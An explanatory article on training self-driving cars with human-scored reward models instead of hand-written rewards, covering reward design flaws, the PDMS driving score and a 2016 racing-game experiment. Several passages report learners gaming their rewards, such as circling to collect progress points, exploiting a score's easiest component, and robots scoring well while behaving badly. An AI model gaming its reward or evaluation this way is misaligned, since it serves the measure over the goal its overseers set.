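# Training self-driving cars on human scores instead of a hand-written reward

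## What does it mean to train a car on a person's scores?

Training a self-driving car on human scores means that people score how well a car drives, a model learns to predict their scores, and the car practises until the model predicts good scores for its driving. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. An engineer usually writes a formula for the reward. Methods that get the reward from people instead are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces how these methods developed in robotics and games before becoming famous for their part in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

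### A car, a camera and a lane

Imagine a car whose one job is to stay in its lane, with one camera pointing forward. The car's *state* at any moment includes its distance from the left line, its angle to the road, its speed, and any bend ahead. The car's computer can't observe the state directly. It has only *sensor readings*, in this case the camera's pictures, which can leave out important parts of the state. For example, a single still frame doesn't show whether the car is drifting towards the line or away from it. Some designers therefore feed in several frames together, as Aradi (2020) notes in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

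An *action* is anything the car can do next, which here means turning the wheel and choosing a speed. The *policy* is the rule that turns readings into actions. It is now usually a neural network, a large function whose internal numbers change slightly with each round of training. Actions also affect later readings. If the car steers left, the camera records a different view of the road a moment later. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats this cycle of seeing, thinking and acting as the basic design of any autonomous robot. For a learner, the cycle means that a bad action does harm both immediately and by determining which situation comes next.

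Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, built almost exactly this car. They mounted a single camera on the roof of a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, and gave a small network the image and the car's speed and steering angle. The network output a steering command between −1 and 1 and a target speed. Its *reward* at each step was the car's forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took control, so the rewards from one attempt added up to the distance covered. On a 250-metre stretch of private road, the safety driver took over about every 7 metres when the car steered randomly and about every 23 metres when it drove straight. After 11 practice attempts, which took 15 minutes, the best version of the trained policy drove the whole stretch without a takeover.

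Nobody told that car which way to turn the wheel. A reward grades what the learner did and leaves it to find out what would have been better, so Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the steering during practice to make the car try things. The learner's aim is also larger than the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a drive, usually with later rewards counted for less:

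return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.

In a simple made-up example, the car earns +1 for each step inside its lane and −1 for each step outside. With γ at 0.9, a car that stays in the lane for good has a return of 10. A car that stays in for five steps and then leaves for good has a return of about −1.8, even though its first five rewards were all +1. A car that starts outside the lane, needs two steps to get back and then stays there has a return of 6.2. Steering back is the right thing to do, and the return reflects that even though the first two rewards are both −1. The choice of γ also sets how far ahead the learner looks. If the car acts ten times a second, a γ of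 0.9 makes rewards more than two or three seconds away count for almost nothing. That horizon is tolerable for keeping a lane but much too short for planning a motorway exit.

### From scores to driving

In the example the +1 and −1 simply arrived from somewhere. When they come from a person, the work has four steps.

1. The car drives, or someone records a drive. The driver can be a human or a half-trained policy, but the recording has to contain poor driving as well as good, or the later steps have nothing to tell apart.
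2. A person watches and scores what the sensors recorded. The score may be good or bad, a grade, or a number, and it may apply to a single frame, a few seconds or a whole drive.
3. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict the scores from the sensor readings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, with the reward model's predictions as the reward.

Step 3 is ordinary curve fitting. The network outputs a number for each scored frame, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between that number and the person's score. If the person scores frames +1 when the car is in the lane and −1 when it is out of the lane, a well-fitted model outputs a number near +1 for an unscored frame of a centred car.

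When a score covers many steps, the model has to divide it among them. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings from 1 to 10 for segments of up to 50 steps, and fitted the model so that its predictions for the single steps add up to the segment's rating. The model can divide a rating of 7 among the steps in any number of ways, and only a large set of other rated segments narrows the choice. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the trade-off in general terms: whole drives give the scorer more context, while single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to score.

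The policy and the reward model are separate networks that both take a picture as input, but the policy outputs a steering command and the reward model outputs a grade. Kaufmann and colleagues list practical benefits of keeping them separate. Engineers can test the reward model by itself, against scores they held back, before any policy trains on it. The reward model can also grade driving that nobody scored, which makes that driving useful too. Once training is over, the policy can drive without the reward model, though some recent systems keep a scoring network on board to choose among several planned trajectories, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026).

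The phrase "human in the loop" covers two arrangements. In the first, people keep scoring during training. As the policy improves and reaches new situations, a person scores some of the new driving to keep the reward model up to date. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this as the standard case, and they stress that the person need not always be present and that the learner does not stop to wait. The drawback is that the policy's objective shifts whenever the reward model changes. In the second arrangement, people finish scoring before the car practises alone. The reward model stays fixed, but if practice takes the car somewhere unlike anything in the scored recordings, nobody is there to correct the model's prediction.

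### Why a person cannot score every step

Most learners need too many rewards for an instructor to give each one, so they need a reward model, even though it is an approximation and doing without one would be simpler. Aradi cites camera-based driving policies that needed 1.5 million steps of practice in one study and 100 million in another. At one score per second, 1.5 million scores take more than 400 hours. A hundred million take nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work, for one training run. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) taught a car in a racing game to keep its lane using about 30,000 labelled frames and 3.5 million frames of practice, so the reward model supplied more than a hundred rewards for every label.

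Kaufmann and colleagues name other obstacles besides effort. Reinforcement learning needs each reward promptly, so a learner that depends on live scores can't learn faster than a person can score. It also needs scores on a consistent scale, which people find hard to maintain step after step.

A patient instructor could have scored every moment of the 15-minute car's training, but it drove on one empty road, and each attempt ended if it went faster than 10 km/h. Its reward actually came from the speedometer and the safety driver's intervention. Current practice shortens the learning by starting from a policy that already imitates human drivers, but it still needs many rewards. In the methods that Yang and colleagues find most widely used, the policy proposes a group of candidate outputs for the same scene, and every one needs a reward before the policy can learn which was better.

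### What else a person can supply

A score is a judgement of one piece of driving, made by someone who is watching rather than driving. Kaufmann and colleagues call it critique, and Metz and colleagues call it rating feedback. Both distinguish it from other things people can give a learner, three of which come up often in work on cars.

A *demonstration* is driving done by the person. Its simplest use is imitation, in which the policy learns to do what the human did given the same picture. Most current driving systems begin this way, but many go beyond imitation because, as Yang and colleagues explain, small errors build on each other. An error in lane position puts the car slightly off the human's line, where it is more likely to make another error, and this can continue until the car leaves the road. Good drivers seldom get into such positions, so the recordings contain few examples of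 getting out of them. A demonstration also requires someone who can do the task, whereas a passenger who could never take a bend smoothly can still tell when the car has failed to. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learners struggle to outperform their demonstrator, and that people often do not drive the way they would want a machine to drive.

A *comparison* says which of two drives is better. It is the commonest raw material for reward models outside driving; *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) gives ranking and comparing as the typical form of human feedback. The usual mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in return into a probability:

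P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

If two drives have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If drive A's return is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. The training program adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the returns, so comparing two drives that both end in a ditch can produce the same answer as comparing two that both stay on the road. Scoring each of the ditch drives "bad" would show that both went wrong.

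A *takeover* happens when a human driver takes control from the automated system. It requires no extra labour, because a safety driver is there anyway, and it marks when somebody lost confidence in the car. Kendall and colleagues ended an attempt when a takeover occurred, so the car stopped earning reward. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) trained a vehicle in real environments, assigning lower returns to actions that made a human step in and higher returns to actions resembling an expert's. What the driver does after taking over can also serve as a demonstration. But takeovers are a coarse signal, because a car that wobbles down its lane gets none, the same as a car that drives smoothly. Kendall and colleagues also point out that takeovers become rare as the car improves, which leaves it less and less to learn from.

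These kinds of feedback can overlap. Metz and colleagues train a reward model on demonstrations by treating them as comparisons in which the demonstrator beats random behaviour, and Yang and colleagues describe a system that turns takeovers into pairs of better and worse driving. But the person still does something different for each kind of feedback, and evidence that one kind works is weak evidence that another will.

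### Judging a picture or measuring a position

All of this labour is worthwhile only if human scores provide something that a formula cannot easily provide. A formula for lane keeping is simple to write, since it can give more reward the closer the car is to the middle of the lane. Aradi found that reward systems for this task almost always use the distance from the centre line. In many simulators the program can read that distance exactly, even when the policy itself sees only the camera image. On a real car the distance has to be worked out from camera images, so engineers must first build another system that finds the lane markings and measures the gap, and then trust its measurements.

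A hand-written reward needs measured quantities, such as distance to the lane edge, speed, and whether a collision occurred. A person can tell whether the car is in its lane just by looking at the picture, and the reward model learns to make the same judgement from the same picture, without any measurements. Hilleli and El-Yaniv turned to an instructor because the commercial game they used did not expose the car's position. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses human raters to judge its recordings of real traffic, and they consider much more than lane position.

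The person's advantage is larger for qualities that have no obvious unit. Yang and colleagues give the examples of whether a lane change is natural and whether a car yields at the right time, which fixed rules often miss. But engineers can read the formula, argue over each term and know what it will reward. To find out what a reward model rewards, they have to show it examples of driving and look at the scores it gives.

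## Why is a reward for driving hard to write by hand?

A hand-written reward has to put everything people want from a drive into one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers had tried to do this and gives four reasons why it is hard. A drive can go well or badly in many respects at once. It affects many people besides the passenger. There is no accepted test for telling a good reward from a bad one. And much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, which tempts designers to reward the car earlier, for behaviour they think will help.

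Knox and colleagues drew their evidence from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten had fully published its reward, its discount factor, the length of its time step and the conditions that ended a drive. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors.

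### Many goals in one number

The things that matter in a drive include progress towards the destination, journey time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Engineers have to find a way to measure each one and decide how much it counts.

Even progress, which looks like the easiest to measure, is hard to reward correctly. The obvious formula rewards the car at each step for the fraction of the route it covers, so that a completed trip adds up to 1. Under this formula, a taxi service that always stops exactly halfway and leaves its passengers there gets the same average reward, 0.5, as one that cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the service that cancels. Rewarding only arrival would separate the two services, but a drop-off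 one street short of the destination would then get no more reward than one on the far side of town. How much stopping short harms a passenger also depends on facts the car rarely has, such as whether a trip to the pharmacy is for urgent medicine or a snack.

Other goals are harder still. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, which have no common unit. Passengers may be frightened when a car brakes late, even if it was never in danger, and surveying them after every ride would be a nuisance and give biased results. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for industry standards that might settle such questions and found none that fitted. The main comfort standard, for instance, covers vibrations that reach passengers' spines. Nine of the publications they reviewed left comfort out of the reward,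 and two others penalised hard braking, which is sometimes necessary for safety.

Most designers multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. The weights determine how many minutes of delay are worth a given risk of injury. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already do this for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. Using money would at least make the trade-offs explicit, but somebody would still have to choose the dollar values. A manufacturer, a regulator, a passenger in a hurry and a cyclist beside the car would probably choose different ones, and the right balance may also vary by region.

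### Paying for behaviour instead of results

If the reward arrives only at the end of a half-hour drive, the learner gets very little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. Designers therefore add *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Standard textbooks advise against this and recommend rewarding the outcome the designer wants, leaving the learner to find out how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The four that did not include the paper by Kendall and colleagues, who trained a car in 15 minutes.

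The shaped rewards increased when a car overtook or kept its distance from other vehicles, and decreased when it left the centre of the lane, changed lanes or turned the wheel at all. Each rule is sensible but sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Penalties for things people care about can also conflict. A penalty for using fuel slightly discourages a car from accelerating out of danger, but with the right weights, the penalty for a collision is far larger, so the car accelerates. There is no right weight for a penalty on lane changes, because nobody wants fewer of them for their own sake. As a learner gets better at collecting a shaping reward, it may give up more of the real goal to get it.

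Shaping often speeds up learning, so this damage can go unnoticed. Of the eight papers that used shaping and were examined in detail, only the one by Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car in a racing game, discusses a harmful effect. Their reward penalized the car for straying from the middle of the track, so it stayed in the middle and never found the fastest line. A well-known failure outside driving is a learner that goes round in circles, collecting a reward for progress on every lap and never reaching its goal.

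There is a safe way to shape. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged if it has this form:

bonus = γ × (value of the next state) − (value of the current state)

The designer can assign any value to each state. Suppose the value is minus the distance to the destination in metres, and γ is 1. Driving 100 metres closer earns a bonus of 100 and driving back loses it, so driving in a circle earns no net bonus. To use this method, the designer must write down the real reward first and keep the bonus separate. None of the eight papers that used shaping described doing this.

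### What a crash should cost

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks that a designer can run on a reward before relying on it. The first is for unsafe shaping. Others are for loopholes that a trained policy has found, goals the designer left out, and goals counted twice, as when one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills. The most revealing checks test how the reward scores a crash.

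One test of a reward compares a drive in which the car travels well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked, so that drive should have the higher return. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten papers examined in detail; in the tenth, collisions could not happen. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher return.

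The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so the car could offset the penalty for a wreck by driving another fiftieth of a millimetre. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a one-kilometre trip, the crash would return 501 and staying parked would return 0. Penalties for delay can have the same effect. In another of the seven papers, staying parked until time ran out would return about −3,700, while driving into a collision would return +175. One of the seven papers concerned a racing game, and the estimates assume particular speeds and route lengths and ignore discounting. However, the gaps are so wide that different assumptions would be unlikely to reverse many of them.

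Getting that order right is only a minimum. A reward can rank a crash below parking and still make reckless driving worthwhile. To find out how much risk it allows, Knox and colleagues look for the *indifference point*, the chance of success at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

return of parking = p × (return of arriving) + (1 − p) × (return of crashing)

Suppose a car earns 100 for completing a 10 km trip, −50 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. If it completes the trip with probability p, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. The car then crashes twice for every trip it completes, and those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 10 km on average does as well as one that stays parked.

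Suppose the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once per million kilometres. At that rate, the car completes about 100,000 trips for each crash and, at 100 points per trip, earns about 10 million points. The crash penalty has to cancel those points, so it must be about −10 million. A penalty of −50 is 200,000 times too small.

The two published rewards that ranked the crash below parking did little better on this check. Under one, driving scored higher than parking as long as the car crashed less than once every 0.11 km. Under the other, the threshold was one crash every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, a rough figure for the added risk from drinking. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving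 scored higher than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

Designers choose such small penalties because a beginner crashes often, and a large penalty can teach it not to drive at all. If it crashes on one trip in ten and the penalty for a crash is 10 million, an average trip is worth about −1 million. Staying parked scores better, so the beginner learns to do that and never improves. With a penalty of 50, the same beginner earns an average of 85 per trip and keeps practising. Knox and colleagues respond that training can begin from a policy that already drives fairly well, or that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Starting from a capable policy has become easier now that most systems first learn by imitation.

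With a single crash penalty, a bump in a car park also counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers set a larger penalty for hitting people. Others multiply the penalty by the square of the car's speed, as in the strictest of the nine rewards. Human scoring can have the same problem, since a scorer who can only answer "good" or "bad" cannot record how bad a crash was.

### Tuning the reward until the car behaves

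Researchers have no accepted test for a reward, so they judge it by how the trained car drives. They write a formula, train a car, watch it drive, adjust the weights and train again. All eight author teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The method catches obvious failures, which may be why the review found no cars driving in circles. But it fits the reward to one learning program under one set of conditions, and the final training run usually lasts longer than the trial runs used to judge the formula.

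Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They ran their experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The learner has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Unlike driving, the game has a true measure of success, so the researchers could check every reward against it.

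In one study, researchers trained learners on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the learners did. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward that produced almost useless learners at 0.99 produced good ones at 0.8. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. How well a reward works therefore depends partly on the program that learns from it.

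In the second part of the study, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to design a reward for the game. Of these, 53% submitted one that would have taught the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid. Of the 22 whose designs Booth and colleagues could check for overfitting, 15 had chosen a reward that did much worse under at least one standard algorithm than another they had tried. All but one of the 30 used shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure of success.

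The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed in isolation. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +1 for being neither, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each number looks reasonable, but when rewards are added up over time, the best strategy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, because fetching food means risking thirst and its penalties on the way. About 83% of the participants scored situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The study covers a single toy problem, but a reward for driving has many more terms, and designers have no true measure of good driving to check it against.

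Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several reward programs, trains a policy on each, and revises the most successful. On one task, pressing a button with a robot arm, eight such rewards produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%. The paper reports that machine-written rewards typically far surpass human ones, though its tests used simulated robots, not cars. Some policies also scored well but behaved badly. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Faster tuning fits a reward more closely to a chosen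 measure, but somebody still has to choose the measure well. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tries to give practitioners a way to test their rewards, using a "reward alignment metric", and includes a study in which people chose between pairs of rewards.

### A shared formula that trains strong planners

The rewards in the 2021 review date from 2017 to 2020, and each team had largely invented its own. Many researchers now use a shared *rule-based driving score* instead. The best known is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), from NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark that tests planners on recordings of real traffic. A planner here is a policy that outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds. An older method measures how far a plan strays from the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that its scores agree better than this older measure with tests in which the car's actions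 change what happens next. The benchmark's first competition drew 463 entries from 143 teams.

To compute the score, a simulator drives the car along the planned trajectory for four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded paths, whatever the car does. A program then checks five things, which *CodeWAM* (2026) defines as follows.

| Part of the score | What the program checks | Value |
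|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Whether the car causes a collision | 1 if not, 0.5 if it hits an object, 0 if it hits a road user |
| Drivable area (DAC) | Whether the whole car stays where cars may drive | 1 or 0 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Whether the car would soon hit something if all kept moving as they are | 1 or 0 |
| Progress (EP) | Distance along the route, relative to a rule-based planner | 0 to 1 |
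| Comfort (C) | Whether acceleration, turning and their rates of change stay within limits | 1 or 0 |

*PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula that combines them:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress gets a score of (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the ride is too jerky, the score falls to 0.75. If a wheel leaves the drivable area, the score falls to 0, because the first two parts multiply everything else. Papers usually report the average over many scenes, multiplied by 100.

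Multiplication removes the worst fault in the older rewards. A car that stands still, safely and comfortably, makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58, while a car that hits another road user scores 0, however far it has travelled. The score therefore ranks standing still above crashing, a check that seven of nine rewards failed. It does much less well on the indifference point. A plan with a 60% chance of a perfect score and a 40% chance of a crash is worth 0.60 on average, slightly more than standing still. Because no plan can score below 0, a crash loses only the points that one good plan would have scored. This may matter little in most recorded scenes, since some available plan makes progress without the gamble, but the formula has nothing like the penalty of 10 million. It also avoids the problem of delayed outcomes by ignoring everything after the fourth second.

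A newer version, the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), adds scores for traffic lights and driving direction to the terms it multiplies, and scores for lane keeping and further comfort checks to the terms it averages. Yang and colleagues say both versions take little compute, are easy to reproduce and are widely used as rewards.

Hand-written scores can produce capable planners. *ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained one without having it imitate human drivers. For each recorded scene, a program computed the EPDMS of 16,384 possible trajectories, obtained by clustering recorded drives, and the network learned to favour those that scored well. On a set of deliberately difficult scenes, the planner scored 45.5 out of 100, the best result among the camera-based planners compared, though the runner-up, which had used human demonstrations, scored 45.3. On more ordinary scenes, the same network scored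 slightly higher when it imitated human drivers (86.2) than when it learned from the EPDMS (85.3).

The reward still needed tuning even with the shared formula. The first version of the planner produced plans that kept changing from one moment to the next, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistent plans. The consistency score rose from 53.8 to 77.2, but the progress score fell from 89.3 to 84.1.

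PDMS has also become less informative as planners have come to score well on it. Of the 21 planners whose PDMS results Yang and colleagues tabulate, 19 score between 88.7 and 91.7, too close together to separate real improvement from chance. They warn that a planner can raise a combined score by exploiting its easiest component. They also note that researchers who combine several rewards still usually set the weights by hand. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines the same concern by comparing planners trained by imitation with versions of the same planners trained further by reinforcement learning, some of them on PDMS itself.

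### A flock of birds and a swerve off the road

Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that PDMS fails in the rare situations where good driving matters most. They say the score gives too much weight to comfort, punishes justified swerves, and depends on labels that unusual hazards may not have. Their paper presents a dataset of such situations and a competing measure based on human ratings.

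The complaint about comfort is the weakest. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that must swerve or brake hard to avoid a falling scooter, when comfort shouldn't matter. But comfort makes up only two-twelfths of the average. A plan that avoids the scooter with an uncomfortable ride but is otherwise perfect scores 0.83, while a smooth plan that causes a collision with the scooter's rider scores 0.

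Swerves are a more serious problem. A driver may put two wheels on the verge to avoid a collision, and PDMS gives that plan 0, the same score as the collision. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) partly addresses this in EPDMS with a filter that drops the penalty for breaking a rule, for example by leaving the road, if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene.

This filter relies on one human driver's choice in each scene. If the human in the recording braked in time, a planner that swerves off the road to safety still scores 0. If the human did swerve off the road, the filter removes the off-road penalty for every plan in that scene, including one that leaves the road on the wrong side. Researchers also have to switch the filter on, and Li and colleagues used the EPDMS as their training reward without it.

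The filter does nothing about missing labels. The program can find a collision only if a person or detection system has already recorded the position and later path of whatever the car would hit. Xu and colleagues show a flock of birds in the road, which is hard to detect and has no clear outline for calculating a time to collision. If the birds have no label, the program doesn't penalize a plan that drives straight through them, though a person watching the video can see them. Engineers can add birds to the list of labelled objects, but Waymo chose its scenes from the strangest 0.03% of its driving, where the next hazard may well be something else that nobody has listed.

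## How did an instructor's good-or-bad labels teach a car to keep its lane?

In 2016, two computer scientists at the Technion in Israel taught a car in a racing game to stay in one lane without a hand-written reward formula. An instructor watched the car drive for about an hour and labelled what she saw as good or bad. A network learned to predict her labels, and the car then practised for four days with those predictions as its only reward. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) give the final account of the experiment in *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*.

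### Driving from the screen alone

The game was Assetto Corsa, one of the most realistic racing games of its day. It was a closed commercial program, so the researchers could not read the car's position and put it into a reward formula, as most earlier work had done with open simulators such as TORCS.

The closed game was more like a real car than a simulator is, because it could not run faster than real time and it kept moving while the computer worked. Hilleli and El-Yaniv note that learners playing Atari games in an open simulator could practise 100 times faster. Capturing a picture, computing the reward, choosing a key and updating the network took about 70 milliseconds, during which the car travelled about a metre with the previous key still pressed.

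Every network in the system received the same two colour screenshots as input, taken half a second apart and shrunk from 1024 × 768 pixels to 192 × 144. The researchers blacked out the speed display so that the networks could not use it. Keyboard commands steered the car, so the only choices at each moment were left, right or neither. A small hand-written program read the speed from the screen and held it at 50 km/h, so the car could not collect reward by parking in its lane. There were no other vehicles on the road.

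### Two hours of imitation

A car that starts with random steering crashes constantly, so training began with imitation. A person played the game for two hours on three tracks while a program recorded, every tenth of a second, the screen and the key she was pressing. This produced about 70,000 examples. She drove as fast as she could while trying to avoid accidents, and she ignored the lane markings, which two of the tracks didn't have.

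The *policy network* learned to predict her key presses. It has four convolutional layers, which pick out patterns in the pictures, and two further layers that combine those patterns into three probabilities, one for each choice of key. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = average of −log(probability the network gave to the key she pressed)

A frame adds 0.11 to the total if the network gave the right key a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave that key 10%. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the total. The trained network had basic driving ability, but nothing in its training data concerned lanes.

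### One hour of labels

The car's next task was to stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road. The instructor watched it drive and labelled each frame +1 if the car was in that lane and −1 if it was anywhere else. She labelled the frames live, and at that pace two labels were easier to give than a range of grades. In about an hour she labelled roughly 30,000 frames. Hilleli and El-Yaniv call this step *reward induction*, because it induces a general reward from a limited set of examples.

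The *reward network* has the same layers as the policy network, except that it ends in a single number between −1 and 1. It started from the policy network's trained values, so it did not have to learn what a road looks like from scratch. Training reduces the average squared difference between label and output. For a frame labelled +1, an output of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04, and an output of −0.5 gives 2.25. The researchers kept back a fifth of the frames for validation, and the network's output agreed with the instructor's label on 97% of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks using Strong and Weak Human Supervision* (2016), describes predicting labels as considerably easier than predicting key presses. This is probably because a picture usually shows whether the car is in its lane, while a driver could reasonably press a key slightly earlier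 or later.

The 97% may overstate how well the reward network works. Frames a tenth of a second apart look almost identical, so if the researchers drew the validation frames at random from the same hour of driving, nearly every one had a near-copy in the training set. The lane labels also came from a single track, Black Cat County, the only one with lane markings, and the car later practised on that same track. The reward network never had to find the lane on an unfamiliar road, and it could have relied partly on scenery.

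The earlier version offers some evidence from a second track, though for an easier judgement. Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a general reward network to output +1 whenever the car was on the road and facing the right way, reusing the imitation recordings as the good examples to save labour. They report that the car also learned successfully with this reward on Mugello, a track that was not in the training data.

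### A substitute driver for dangerous moments

The third network, the *safety network*, was meant to prevent crashes during practice. To collect data for it, a person alternated between driving normally and deliberately driving on or beyond the edge of the road. Frames with the car on the road and facing the right way got the label +1, and all other frames got −1. The network had the same design and squared-error loss as the reward network, but its output estimated how safe the car's situation was.

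During practice, the safety network decided who drove:

driver = imitation policy, if the safety output is below a threshold
driver = the learner, otherwise

The imitation policy kept control until the car was out of danger. Hilleli and El-Yaniv say this substitute suited their game but might not suit other tasks. A physical car, for instance, might stop completely and hand over control to a human.

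### Four days of practice

In the last stage the car learned by *double deep Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning. This method trains a fourth network, the *Q-network*, which takes the same two pictures and outputs three numbers, one for each choice of key. Each number estimates the return the car will get if it makes that choice now and drives as well as possible afterwards. The car makes the choice with the highest number, except that 5% of the time it chooses at random to try things out.

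The network cannot observe a return directly, because it receives one reward at a time. It therefore builds a target from the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the next frame:

target = reward + 0.9 × (estimated return of the best choice in the next frame)

loss = average of (target − estimate for the choice it made)²

Suppose the car is in its lane and gets a reward of 1, and the best choice in the next frame has an estimated return of 6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the network had estimated 5, training raises the estimate towards 6.4. The method is called "double" because the current network picks the best next choice, but an older copy of the network estimates that choice's return. If one network did both, it would tend to pick choices it had overestimated, and those errors would build up in the targets.

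The reward in this formula is only the reward network's output for the current frame. The researchers added no term for progress or collisions, so a crash lowered the return only because it usually left the car outside its lane.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv started the Q-network from the policy network, but the policy network outputs probabilities and the Q-network outputs returns, which here can range from −10 to 10. They therefore kept the layers that process the pictures and replaced the final layer's weights with small random values. At first they let the imitation policy drive and trained only the Q-network's last two layers, so that its estimates would be sensible before it began driving. After that, they trained all its layers. The car practised for 3.5 million frames, and each update drew on the latest 5,000 frames, or about eight minutes of driving.

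### Thousands of crashes on the way

The researchers recorded an accident whenever the speed shown on the display changed by more than a set amount between successive readings. This crude rule could miss a gentle scrape along a barrier or count one messy crash twice. The table gives the average number of accidents per epoch, which is 15,000 frames or about 25 minutes of driving.

| How the learner started | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
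|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| From imitation | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| From imitation, with safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

At first, the randomly started car had an accident about every 13 seconds. Starting from imitation cut that rate by almost half, but the benefit lasted only about 12 epochs, or five hours. After that, the two cars had accidents equally often, until the last period, when the randomly started car had slightly fewer. Over all 120 epochs, the figures add up to about 6,500 accidents for the random start and 6,200 for the imitation start.

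The safety network made a more lasting difference. It brought the total down to about 3,400 accidents, and in the last period the car crashed about half as often as the others. Part of that improvement came from the imitation policy, which was driving in many of the most dangerous moments. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report that this policy took over less and less often as the learner improved.

*Ignition* (2018), another paper on driving in Assetto Corsa, comments that the safety network limited the actions available to the final model. This worry is reasonable, since a car that drives well only when another network can take over has not fully learned to drive. But Hilleli and El-Yaniv say that by the final epochs, the car trained from imitation without a safety network could also complete the track without accidents. The safety network seems to have reduced accidents during training, but not to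 have been necessary for learning to drive.

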